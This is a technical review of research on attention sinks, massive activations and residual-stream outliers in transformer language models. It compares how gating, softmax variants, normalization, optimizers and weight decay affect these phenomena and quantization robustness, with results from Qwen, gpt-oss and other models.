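The gains were smaller in an ordinary model with 1.7 billion weights. After 3.5 trillion tokens, its perplexity was 6.13 with gates and 6.18 without. Gates also made training more stable. In a deeper version of this model, the ungated run diverged at a high learning rate, while the gated run reached a better perplexity at that rate than at a lower one.

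The gated and ungated models differed more after Qiu, Wang and colleagues extended them to longer texts. Both had been trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and at that length they scored 79.8 and 79.5 on RULER, a test of long texts. The researchers then extended them to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that rescales the position information. After that, the gated model scored 72.9 at 32,000 tokens and 58.8 at 128,000, while the ungated one scored 37.9 and 31.7. Sinks evidently did little harm at the trained length. The researchers suspect that sinks depend on finely adjusted attention scores, which YaRN disturbs.

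### Heads abstain case by case

Sun, Canziani and colleagues studied what information a gate needs by training Llama-style models with 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and varying the gate's input. The sink ratio is the share of heads with a sink.

| Gate | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Reads the current state, one factor per channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
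| Reads the current state, one factor per head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Reads the current state, one factor for all heads | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| Fixed, one factor per head | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| Reads only the token's position | 41.1% | 1,755 | 10.1 |
| Reads only the token's starting vector | 31.1% | 1,966 | 10.0 |

With a fixed gate, which can switch a head off permanently, the sink ratio fell only from 46.0 to 41.3 percent. If most sinks belonged to heads that are never useful, training could have closed those heads and removed most of the sinks. Most heads with a sink must therefore be useful for some inputs, as were the nearly dead heads in the small softpick model.

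A token's position does not determine when a head should make no update either. A gate that uses the token's starting vector, which identifies the word but not its context, does somewhat better and lowers the sink ratio to 31 percent. The ratio drops sharply only when each head has its own gate and that gate takes as input the current state, which by then contains information from the preceding text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that a sink works as an implicit gate whose setting depends on the input.

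The fixed gate halved the largest activation, from 3,818 to 1,884. Its factors add nothing to what the model can compute, as in the experiment by Qiu, Wang and colleagues, so a large part of the outlier's size must depend on how training proceeds rather than on what the heads have to do. This fits the earlier finding that outliers can keep growing long after further growth has stopped helping the head.

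A gate cannot replace a sink in every case, because the gate's factor depends only on the current token's vector. The share of attention that goes to a sink also depends on how well the other tokens' keys match the query. In the first layer, for example, the current token's vector contains nothing yet about its neighbours, so the factor of a gate on Gemma 7B's apostrophe head could not depend on whether the previous token was an apostrophe. Miller's softmax or a learned sink logit would work, since either one compares the best match with a threshold. This limitation of gates may be one reason a few sinks remain in gated models.

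### Gates do not remove every kind of outlier

Qiu, Huang and colleagues got a much weaker effect in 2026. In their models, which had 2 billion weights and were trained on 120 billion tokens, gates lowered the largest activation only from about 6,000 to 2,800. They report that the gates suppressed the attention sinks and the massive activations, and that what remained were mostly residual sinks, which are channels with large activations related to normalization. A model's largest activation can be a massive activation or come from a residual sink, so it can stay high even after a gate suppresses the massive activations. They reduced the residual sinks with a second gate after each normalization step.

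They also clipped the residual stream during training to test whether the models need large values. Without gates, training failed with clipping at 100, but with gates, clipping at 10 raised the final loss only from 1.957 to 1.960. Large activations are therefore nearly essential when attention heads rely on softmax to avoid making an update, and gates remove most of that need.

There is less evidence on quantized accuracy than on outliers, and neither of the two gating comparisons above measured accuracy after quantization. Qiu, Huang and colleagues quantized a gated mixture-of-experts model with 24 billion weights to W4A4, using a 4-bit floating-point format. Its average score on 11 tests fell from 52.7 to 50.9, a moderate loss for 4-bit activations. But they did not quantize an ungated version of the same model, so the result does not show how much of the robustness comes from the gates.

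### Qwen3.5 and other released models

Chen, Tian and colleagues measured the largest activations in 24 released models on the same 5,000 texts (about 19.5 million tokens). Twenty of the models had massive activations by the 2024 definition. Three of the four exceptions are Qwen3.5 models, whose softmax layers have gates. The table compares Qwen3.5 with its two predecessors.

| Type of model | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | Qwen3.5 |
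|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 billion weights | 13,248 | 17,664 | 956 |
| 27 to 32 billion weights | 30,848 | 35,328 | about 1,850 |
| Mixture of experts, 30 to 35 billion weights | – | 1,512 | 132 |

From Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, the peak fell by a factor of 11 to 19 in each row. This drop can't be attributed to the gates alone, because Qwen3.5 also replaces three out of every four softmax layers with linear attention, which doesn't use softmax, and other parts of the training may have changed too.

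The experiments by Qiu, Huang and colleagues help separate the two changes, because they tried both in otherwise similar models of 2 billion weights:

| Largest activation | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax in every layer | 6,000 | 2,800 |
| Softmax in one layer out of four | 1,800 | 1,100 |

The gates alone lowered the peak by a factor of about two. Replacing softmax layers had a larger effect, and the two changes together lowered the peak by a factor of 5.5. The drop between the Qwen generations is much larger, so either the effects grow with scale or something else in Qwen3.5 contributes.

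Peaks vary just as widely for reasons unrelated to gates. Qwen3's mixture-of-experts model has no attention gates, yet its peak is about 1/23 that of the ordinary Qwen3 model of similar size. The peak is 1,656 in Google's 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 and 696,320 in the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3. A low peak in a released model is therefore weak evidence about how its heads avoid making an update.

In Qwen3-Next, an earlier Alibaba model with gates, Qiu, Huang and colleagues found weaker sinks than in the other models they examined. After they averaged the activations over all layers, the maximum was only 38.5. Channel 1572 still had larger activations than the other channels at nearly every token.

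### Conflicting findings on gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, with about 20 and 120 billion weights. Each attention head has a learned sink logit, so if the no-op explanation is right, the models should have weak sinks on real tokens and no massive activations. Qiu, Huang and colleagues report both findings, and found only residual sinks.

Chen, Tian and colleagues, however, measured a value of 43,008 in the residual stream of the 20-billion-weight version. This is about 7,200 times the median activation at the same token, 5.9, so it easily meets the definition of a massive activation. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) also found sinks on the first token of gpt-oss, mainly in the middle layers.

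Part of the disagreement over sinks probably comes from averaging across layers. Layers in gpt-oss alternate between attention to the whole text and attention to nearby tokens only. In the local layers, most tokens cannot attend to the first token, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw sink strength rise and fall accordingly from layer to layer. Qiu, Huang and colleagues averaged their attention maps over all layers, which would make these sinks look much weaker.

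Averaging across layers less easily explains the disagreement over massive activations. Chen, Tian and colleagues report that the peaks in gpt-oss rise sharply in the early or middle layers and then stay high. If a value of 43,000 lasted for half of the layers, the average across all layers would still be more than 21,000.

The choice of texts may matter more. Chen, Tian and colleagues took the maximum over millions of tokens, so their figure could come from a small share of the texts. The hundredth-largest value in the same layer was still 42,240, so the maximum was not an isolated value, but a hundred values could come from as little as 2 percent of the 5,000 texts. Qiu, Huang and colleagues averaged over their inputs and would miss a spike that occurs only rarely or only after a particular opening token. The two sizes of gpt-oss may also differ.

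At least the smaller gpt-oss has massive activations, since a direct measurement of a spike is stronger evidence than an average that shows none. Its sink logits seem to reduce the use of real tokens as sinks but not eliminate it. Zuhri and colleagues found a similar result in the small models they trained, where a sink logit reduced both sinks and outliers but removed neither.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss may keep the first token's massive activations so that heads can add a constant, which they cannot do with the extra entry because it has no value vector. If so, the learned key and value biases of 2024 should remove more of the outliers than a sink logit does, but nobody in these studies trained the two side by side. The model may also keep the activations because the sink logit is fixed, while a real token's score can vary with the query.

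### Spikes form where softmax needs them

Unlike ordinary transformers, hybrid models mix softmax attention layers with linear attention layers, so they can be used to test whether massive activations arise because of softmax. If so, the activations should appear near the softmax layers and be less common elsewhere.

Linear attention does not compare each token with all earlier ones. It keeps a running summary of fixed size, a matrix $S_t$, which it updates at each token:

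$$S_t = F_t\,S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t, \qquad y_t = q_t\,S_t$$

Here $F_t$ controls how much of the old summary remains, and $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ are row vectors. The weights need not sum to one, so a query that matches nothing in the summary can produce a small output.

In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (August 2026) examined hybrids with five kinds of linear attention and 340 million or 1.3 billion weights. They first took models with one softmax layer in every twelve and, for 500 texts, recorded where the main sink token's activation was largest in each run of linear layers. In at least 99.4 percent of cases, it was largest directly before the next softmax layer.

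In one model, they traced a single spike. Layer 11 wrote a large value into one channel of the sink token. Later tokens attended to the sink token in layer 12, the softmax layer, which also added a value of the opposite sign that cancelled most of the spike. This short-lived spike is closer to step three of the 2023 hypothesis than the long-lived spike in Llama 2-7B is.

The difference seems to depend on how soon the next softmax layer follows. When softmax layers are close together, the spike mostly stays in place between them. In hybrids with 1.3 billion weights that use Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear attention also found in Qwen3.5, the activations between two spikes averaged 18 percent of the spikes' height when one layer in twelve used softmax, 27 percent when one in six did, and 78 percent when one in three did.

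Su and colleagues tested whether the softmax layer determines the spike's position by training 24-layer models with a single softmax layer placed early, midway or late. The spike moved with the layer. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of released models, because only the layer's position changed.

They then added gates to the softmax layers. The spikes became much smaller, but a weak peak remained directly before the softmax layer and became more visible as training continued. Removing the gates that Gated DeltaNet normally applies to its output enlarged the spikes only moderately, even though this changed many more layers. Qwen3.5 shows the same pattern, with peaks that are lower than Qwen3's but still line up with its gated softmax layers.

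Models without such gates depend heavily on these few values. In six trained Gated DeltaNet hybrids, the researchers set the four largest channels of the first token to zero before every softmax layer. Average accuracy on ten tests fell from 51.6 to 29.4 percent. In two of the models, they also tried zeroing four random channels, which had almost no effect. Accuracy fell most on tasks that require finding a detail in a long text. On the hardest of three such tests, it fell from 36.9 to 4.3 percent. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, it fell only from 70.1 to 66.8 percent.

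One further result does not follow from the no-op explanation. Su and colleagues artificially kept the spikes high in the linear layers between two softmax layers, where no head needs a sink. In the two models where one layer in three uses softmax, this raised average accuracy on four retrieval tests without retraining, from 28.9 to 34.0 percent in one and from 47.1 to 50.6 percent in the other. The higher values may have helped the later softmax layers, which read the same residual stream. Large activations on the first token may also be useful to layers without softmax.

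## 2024 to 2026: outliers and abstaining heads come apart

From 2024 on, several groups trained models in which attention sinks and outliers do not occur together. These results conflict with part of the 2023 hypothesis, which was that heads that need to abstain create sinks, and that the sinks require outliers. Gates are consistent with the hypothesis, because they usually shrink both sinks and outliers.

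### Sinks without large outliers

Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed one design choice at a time in the 7-billion-weight models they also used to compare gates. Three of the changes concern normalization. Sandwich normalization rescales each block's output as well as its input:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{RMSNorm}\big(F(\text{RMSNorm}(x))\big)$$

A variant normalizes only the queries and keys on the input side. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$, applied to each channel separately, so a large value in one channel no longer shrinks the others.

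| Normalization | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, only queries and keys on the input side | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The largest activation fell by 86 to 98 percent, but sinks remained about as common or became more common. Sandwich normalization limits how much a single block can add. These models have 4,096 channels, so a normalized output (with $\gamma$ at 1) cannot exceed 64 in any channel, and reaching 520 takes at least nine blocks. The DynamicTanh model still used the first token as its sink, but the researchers did not work out how its heads recognise that token.

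Sinks therefore do not need large outliers. This contradicts the strong version of the 2023 hypothesis, in which a head needs extreme activations to abstain. It agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which ordinary queries and keys can produce a large enough logit gap, and with the part of step three that attributes outlier growth to normalization. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that these heads abstain only if their sinks have small value vectors, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not report.

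The feed-forward block that produces the outlier in step three turned out not to be essential. When the researchers replaced every feed-forward block with a single linear layer, the largest activation was 688 and 58.9 percent of heads had a sink. When they used extra attention layers instead, the figures were 637 and 73.9 percent. These models build up their outliers over several layers, whereas the usual feed-forward block can produce one in a single step.

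Increasing the size of the heads, by contrast, increased both sinks and outliers. As the dimension $d_k$ of the query and key vectors rose from 8 to 128, the share of heads with a sink rose from 4.1 to 46.0 percent and the largest activation rose from 291 to 3,818. Sun, Canziani and colleagues think larger heads have more room to keep the sink's key apart from other keys. The score formula may also contribute. If all coordinates have size 1 and the query and key point the same way, the score is $\sqrt{d_k}$, or 2.8 for 8 dimensions and 11.3 for 128. Small heads therefore need larger query and key coordinates to reach the same logit gap.

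### Does DynamicTanh harm training?

Qiu, Huang and colleagues also tried DynamicTanh in a 2-billion-weight model. It trained successfully only at the lowest learning rate they tried, 0.0005, and its final loss was 2.216, against 1.964 for the model with RMSNorm, which makes its perplexity about 29 percent higher. They conclude that normalization, and the outliers that act through it, are essential for stable training. However, DynamicTanh did not worsen performance in the experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues.

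Learning rates could explain part of the disagreement. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained both their models at 0.0003. Qiu, Huang and colleagues compared DynamicTanh at 0.0005 with a baseline at 0.0043, nearly nine times as high, and did not report a baseline at the lower rate. DynamicTanh may work well at low learning rates but prevent a model from benefiting from high ones.

Gates reduced the difference between the DynamicTanh and RMSNorm models. With gated attention, the DynamicTanh model trained at a learning rate of 0.002 and reached a loss of 2.041. Adding a gate after each DynamicTanh step lowered the loss to 1.969, compared with 1.951 for an RMSNorm model with gates in the same places. Sandwich normalization is the less contentious example of sinks without large outliers, because it slightly improved perplexity.

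### How sinks could cause outliers during training

Because normalization hides most of a vector's size from the next block, it is odd that training makes the sink's vector so large. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients. For a sink at position $s$, the gradient on its value vector is

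$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_s} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_t}$$

Every token that attends to the sink passes part of its gradient back to the sink. Suppose 2,000 tokens each give the first token 90 percent of their attention. Any component their gradients share then adds up to 1,800 times its size in a single token's gradient, while unrelated components of equal size add up to about 40 times. In six models with 0.1 to 9 billion weights, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. Chen, Lin and Yao call this a gradient sink.

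RMSNorm passes gradient back to earlier layers roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the vector it normalized. Massive activations would therefore protect the rest of the network from the gradients that collect at the sink.

To test this, the researchers weakened those gradients in another way. Their method, V-scale, multiplies each value vector by a factor that is small for short vectors:

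$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\,v$$

Sinks have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. If $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is a hundredth of $C$, only 1 to 3 percent of the gradient gets through. In a model with 0.3 billion weights, the typical gradient at the first token fell from 40 to 5.6 times the average of its neighbours. The massive activations clearly shrank, but the sinks stayed strong.

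V-scale also changes the head's output, so the researchers trained a control that keeps the output formula the same and changes only the gradients. The result was similar, which is strong evidence that the size of the outliers depends on how gradients flow during training, and not only on what the heads have to compute.

Chen, Lin and Yao also quantized the weights and activations of 1-billion-weight models to 8 bits and tested how well the models could find facts in texts of 2,048 tokens. With one fixed activation scale per tensor, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to nearly zero, while the V-scale model kept much of its accuracy. With a separate scale for each token, both models stayed close to their 16-bit results.

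The finding is consistent with the first step of the 2023 chain, in which heads form sinks in order to abstain, but it makes the outlier a consequence of training with a sink instead of the means of creating one. However, the theory shows that large activations reduce gradients without explaining why training should produce them, since gradient descent lowers the loss and does not aim for small gradients. A simpler interpretation is that the strong, steady gradient at the sink makes the activations grow, much as Guo and colleagues proposed, and that V-scale weakens this effect.

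McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, confirmed that the gradient falls as the token's vector grows. When they switched off large channels one at a time, the product of gradient and vector size barely changed. The effect depended on the size of the whole vector, and the largest channel was only one of several contributors to that size. They also point out that the theory gives a minimum size for the vector but no maximum, so it cannot explain why the growth ends.

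### Large outliers with few sinks

Outliers without sinks would be a more serious problem for the 2023 hypothesis. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report them in models trained to predict tokens only from long contexts. They fed the models whole texts but excluded the early positions from the loss.

| Positions included in the loss | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
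| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Leaving out the early positions made sinks rare and raised the largest activation, in one case elevenfold. The researchers conclude that most sinks exist to help the model predict from short contexts.

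The way they measured sinks weakens this conclusion. They used only 64-token texts, but the models in the last four rows never had to predict anything before position 1,024. Heads in these models may use the first token as a sink at later positions, where the measurement would miss it. That would help explain the very large activations. Measuring attention at positions after 1,024 would show whether this happens.

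A comparison of training lengths avoids this problem and suggests that sinks can become more common as outliers shrink. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their standard model on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, the share of heads with a sink rose from 46.0 to 63.3 percent, while the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848.

### Channels that are large at every token

Residual sinks, which are channels that are large at nearly every token, are the clearest exception to the 2023 hypothesis. Such a channel cannot mark one token to receive unused attention. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found residual sinks in gated models, in gpt-oss and in a model that used only linear attention, where the largest activation was 510. The outliers in the linear-attention model cannot come from heads that abstain through softmax, because that model has no softmax attention.

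They propose that residual sinks control the size of the other channels through RMSNorm, and call this outlier-driven rescaling. Let $r^2$ be the outlier's share of the vector's squared length, $\gamma_o$ the learned scale in its channel, and 1 the scale in all other channels. The root-mean-square size of the normalized vector is then

$$\sqrt{(1-r^2) + \gamma_o^2\, r^2}$$

Their models have 2,048 channels. If the ordinary channels have size 1 and $\gamma_o$ is close to zero, an outlier of 100 reduces the result to 0.41 and an outlier of 400 reduces it to 0.11. The network can therefore scale the whole input to the next block up or down by adjusting one channel. Similarly, an attention sink's share of the softmax attention reduces the shares of all other tokens.

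Residual sinks seem to contribute little themselves, like attention sinks, which have small value vectors. In a gated model with 24 billion weights, Qiu, Huang and colleagues found a residual sink in channel 304, where the learned scale was as low as 0.004. At that scale, the channel could pass on at most 0.18, because a normalized value in this model cannot exceed 45. But small scales do not prove that the purpose of residual sinks is rescaling. In a 51-million-weight model, McClendon and colleagues found that across all large channels, the larger the channel, the smaller its learned scale, so training may simply compensate for any channel that has grown large.

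Clipping experiments by Qiu, Huang and colleagues give limited support to the idea that models need residual sinks. Clipping raised the loss of gated models by 0.001 to 0.003, which they take as evidence that the sinks are useful, but such a small increase also means that these models could almost do without them. In ungated models, even clipping activations at 1,000 caused repeated jumps in the loss and a final increase of 0.006.

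Replacing SiLU, which has no upper limit, with a function that stays between 0 and 1 in the feed-forward blocks had a similar effect. Without gated attention, this lowered the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 but raised the loss by 0.011. With gated attention, the bounded function did slightly better than SiLU. Models therefore seem to depend less on large activations once they have another way to control the size of attention outputs.

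The most direct test was to build the rescaling into the model. GatedNorm adds a small gate after each normalization step:

$$y' = \sigma\big(W_2\,\text{SiLU}(W_1 y)\big)\odot y$$

where $y$ is the normalized vector and $W_1$ reduces it to 16 numbers before $W_2$ expands them again. In a gated 2-billion-weight model, this lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. It slowed training by about 5 percent.

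A simpler version of the gate multiplies all channels by the same factor, which is almost what an outlier does through RMSNorm. It reduced the residual sinks about as much as the full gate did, but hardly improved the loss. This is good evidence for the rescaling account, and it suggests the improvement in loss comes from controlling channels separately.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues also tried a method they call PreAffine, which multiplies each channel by a learned number just before normalization. A moderate activation can then act like a large one. PreAffine lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 640 in the 2-billion-weight model and from 1,960 to 988 in the 24-billion-weight model. They quantized the larger model to 4 bits, with the following average scores on 11 tests:

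| Model | 16 bits | W4A4 | W4A4 with SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention | 52.71 | 50.89 | 51.23 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 52.99 | 49.84 | 50.23 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.43 | 53.56 |

PreAffine halved the peak but made quantization more harmful, so a lower peak in the residual stream does not guarantee robustness. PreAffine moves the outlier instead of removing the need for it. GatedNorm lost the least from quantization, 1.4 points without SmoothQuant, compared with 1.8 for gated attention alone. Most of its 2.5-point lead in W4A4 already existed at 16 bits, so GatedNorm seems to help more by improving the model than by protecting it from quantization.

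One older result is hard to fit into this division between two kinds of outlier. OPT's outlier channels are large at all tokens, which makes them residual sinks, yet gated attention alone removed most of the outliers in Bondarenko and colleagues' small OPT model. The small model may have had mostly massive activations, or gated attention may reduce residual sinks under some training conditions.

### Adam and the coordinate axes

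In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues attribute sinks to softmax and outliers to Adam, and treat the two as separate problems. They deal with the sinks by adding 1 to the denominator of softmax, as Miller had proposed.

They blame Adam for the outliers because the outliers occupy a few fixed channels. Plain gradient descent does not favor particular coordinates, because rotating all the weights and gradients would only rotate each step. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so the choice of coordinates matters. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradients with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step, and rotates the step back.

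The table shows results for two types of model with 130 million weights. Its second column gives the share of cases in which a head attended most to the first token.

| Model and training | First token most attended | Kurtosis at the first token | Kurtosis at other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ordinary | 52.7% | 515 | 142 |
| GPT-2, softmax with 1 added | 2.4% | 175 | 144 |
| GPT-2, OrthoAdam | 42.4% | 446 | 20 |
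| GPT-2, both changes | 1.9% | 10 | 7 |
| Llama 2, ordinary | 10.5% | 435 | 170 |
| Llama 2, softmax with 1 added | 1.6% | 208 | 181 |
| Llama 2, OrthoAdam | 10.3% | 436 | 170 |
| Llama 2, both changes | 1.7% | 4 | 7 |

In GPT-2, the new softmax mainly reduced outliers at the first token, while OrthoAdam mainly reduced them at the other tokens. This looks like the distinction between massive activations and residual sinks. But in the Llama-style model, OrthoAdam had no effect by itself, and combining it with the new softmax removed nearly all the outliers. The two causes therefore interact, so the problems are related.

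Normalization also affects kurtosis. In shorter GPT-2 runs with both changes, Kaul and colleagues measured a kurtosis of 3.0 when RMSNorm had a single learned scale for all channels, and 381 when it had the usual separate scale for each channel. A likely reason is that separate scales treat individual channels differently again, even if the optimizer does not. Plain gradient descent also kept kurtosis between 3 and 5, though those models trained for eight times as long.

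The combination made the model easier to quantize. Converting an ordinary GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion weights to 8-bit weights and activations, with one scale per tensor, raised its perplexity from 13.44 to 15.19. The modified model's perplexity rose only from 13.33 to 13.43. Kurtosis and peak size do not measure the length of the first token's vector, so it may still be unusually long. OrthoAdam may work partly by spreading a large vector over many channels, as QuaRot does after training, which would make quantization easier without shortening the vector.

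### Removing normalization

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) compared several types of normalization in models with about 130 million weights. Outliers appeared with LayerNorm and RMSNorm, and in both pre-norm and post-norm models. They were strongest with a version of RMSNorm that has no learned scale $\gamma$. Earlier studies of BERT had linked outliers to unusually large values of $\gamma$, but these results show that outliers can form without it.

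They then designed the Outlier Protected block, which leaves out the usual normalization steps. It multiplies its output by a number below 1 to keep the residual stream from growing too fast. It also limits the attention scores, usually by normalizing the queries and keys, because training became unstable without a limit. At 1.2 billion weights, a model built from these blocks and an ordinary model both reached a perplexity of 13.9, and kurtosis in the new model stayed at about 20 or below.

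He and colleagues got their best quantized result by combining this block with SOAP, an optimizer that, unlike Adam, does not rescale each weight's gradient separately in the model's own coordinates. Converting an OPT-125m model trained this way to 8-bit weights and activations raised its perplexity from 14.71 to 14.87, while the same conversion raised the perplexity of an ordinary model trained with Adam from 16.00 to 63.4. Their model is at least as robust to quantization as the gated OPT-125m model of 2023, although it has no added gate that lets heads abstain.

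A defender of the no-op explanation might answer that limiting the attention scores also limits the logit gap, so the new block could be weakening the sinks. But such a limit does not necessarily eliminate sinks, since the model by Sun, Canziani and colleagues that normalized queries and keys still had them in 42 percent of its heads.

### Weight decay

In experiments by McClendon and colleagues, weight decay limited the outliers, although their paper's subtitle refers to "weight-decay-driven growth". They continued training a 51-million-weight model from near the point where its activations were largest, with and without weight decay. The median activation fell by 11 percent with weight decay, even though the learning rate stayed constant, and kept rising without it.

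They also trained with different amounts of weight decay $\lambda$. The largest value that the outlier reached was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so a quarter of the weight decay gave an outlier about twice as large. A simple balance reproduces this. If training pushes an outlier of size $m$ upwards with a force proportional to $1/m$, and weight decay pulls it down in proportion to $m$, then

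$$\frac{dm}{dt} \propto \frac{c}{m} - \lambda m$$

where $c$ is a constant. Growth stops at $m = \sqrt{c/\lambda}$. With no weight decay, there is no point of balance, and the size of the outlier depends on how long training lasts.

This agrees with the run by Sun, Canziani and colleagues in which the largest activation rose to 12,275 without weight decay. Perplexity got worse in that run, so the extra size did not appear to help the model. The balance does not explain why outliers later shrink, though. In McClendon and colleagues' standard run, the weights that write the outlier were still growing while the outlier shrank.

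Their measurements also support the claim that Adam contributes to the large channels. In Pythia-410m, an open model with 410 million weights, the raw gradients on the weights behind these channels were far too weak to counteract weight decay, but they were strong enough after Adam rescaled them. This fits Guo and colleagues' explanation of the channels' growth.

The choice of channels appears to be accidental. Three copies of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed shared none of their three largest sink channels. No single channel was critical to the sink in one copy tested at an early checkpoint. Setting any one of the three to zero lowered the attention to the sink by at most 1.5 percentage points, while setting all three to zero lowered it by 8 points.

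Optimizers and weight decay can explain how large an outlier gets and which channel it occupies, but not why massive activations occur at the same few tokens that attract attention. Abstaining heads may explain this, since changes to softmax affect the outliers at the first token most.

### Do sinks have other purposes?

An and colleagues describe sinks as context-dependent scaling factors. They trained models with different additions to attention to see which would make outliers unnecessary. Two versions added a learned vector to the head's output, either fixed or with a strength that depended on the query. Two others could also weaken the rest of the output, using either a learned key and value inside the softmax or a separate factor. Only these two prevented outliers. A constant contribution is therefore not enough to explain the outliers, contrary to Sun, Chen and colleagues' suggestion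 that sinks mainly supply a bias.

Scaling is compatible with abstaining, because abstaining is scaling to nearly zero. The gate that could not go below 50 percent removed hardly any sinks, so reaching values near zero must be an important part of what sinks do.

Barbero and colleagues argue that abstaining prevents what they call over-mixing, in which tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart after many attention layers. The abstaining and over-mixing explanations are compatible, because in their account abstaining is how tokens stay distinct.

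If sinks prevent over-mixing, they should also matter more in deep models and long texts. A head might then need a sink even when it could find something mildly relevant. In experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the share of heads with a sink did not rise with training length. It was 46.3 percent after training on up to 1,024 tokens and 46.0 percent after training on up to 4,096. But they measured sinks on 64-token texts, so this result is only weak evidence about long ones.

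Sun, Canziani and colleagues themselves favour the idea that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby tokens, because they found that heads with a sink mostly attend to nearby tokens. This seems to be largely the same as abstaining, because adding a sink to a softmax reduces every other token's share of attention by the same factor. Suppose a nearby token has a score of 10 and 4,000 distant tokens each have a score of 0. Without a sink, the nearby token gets 85 percent of the attention and the distant ones get 15 percent in total. Adding a sink with a score of 10 lowers these shares to 46 and 8 percent, but the ratio between them stays the same, so the sink doesn't make the head any more selective in favour of nearby tokens.

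The sink makes a difference when no nearby token is relevant. The head then abstains, and the distant tokens receive only 15 percent of the attention, whereas without the sink they would receive all of it.

The two explanations make different predictions about short texts. If sinks served only to suppress distant tokens, they would be of little use in a text of 64 tokens. If they give a head with nothing to add somewhere to put its attention, they should be useful in a text of any length. In 64-token texts, 46 percent of the heads in the standard model had a sink. This favors the second explanation, though some of those heads may have learned to form sinks from longer texts.
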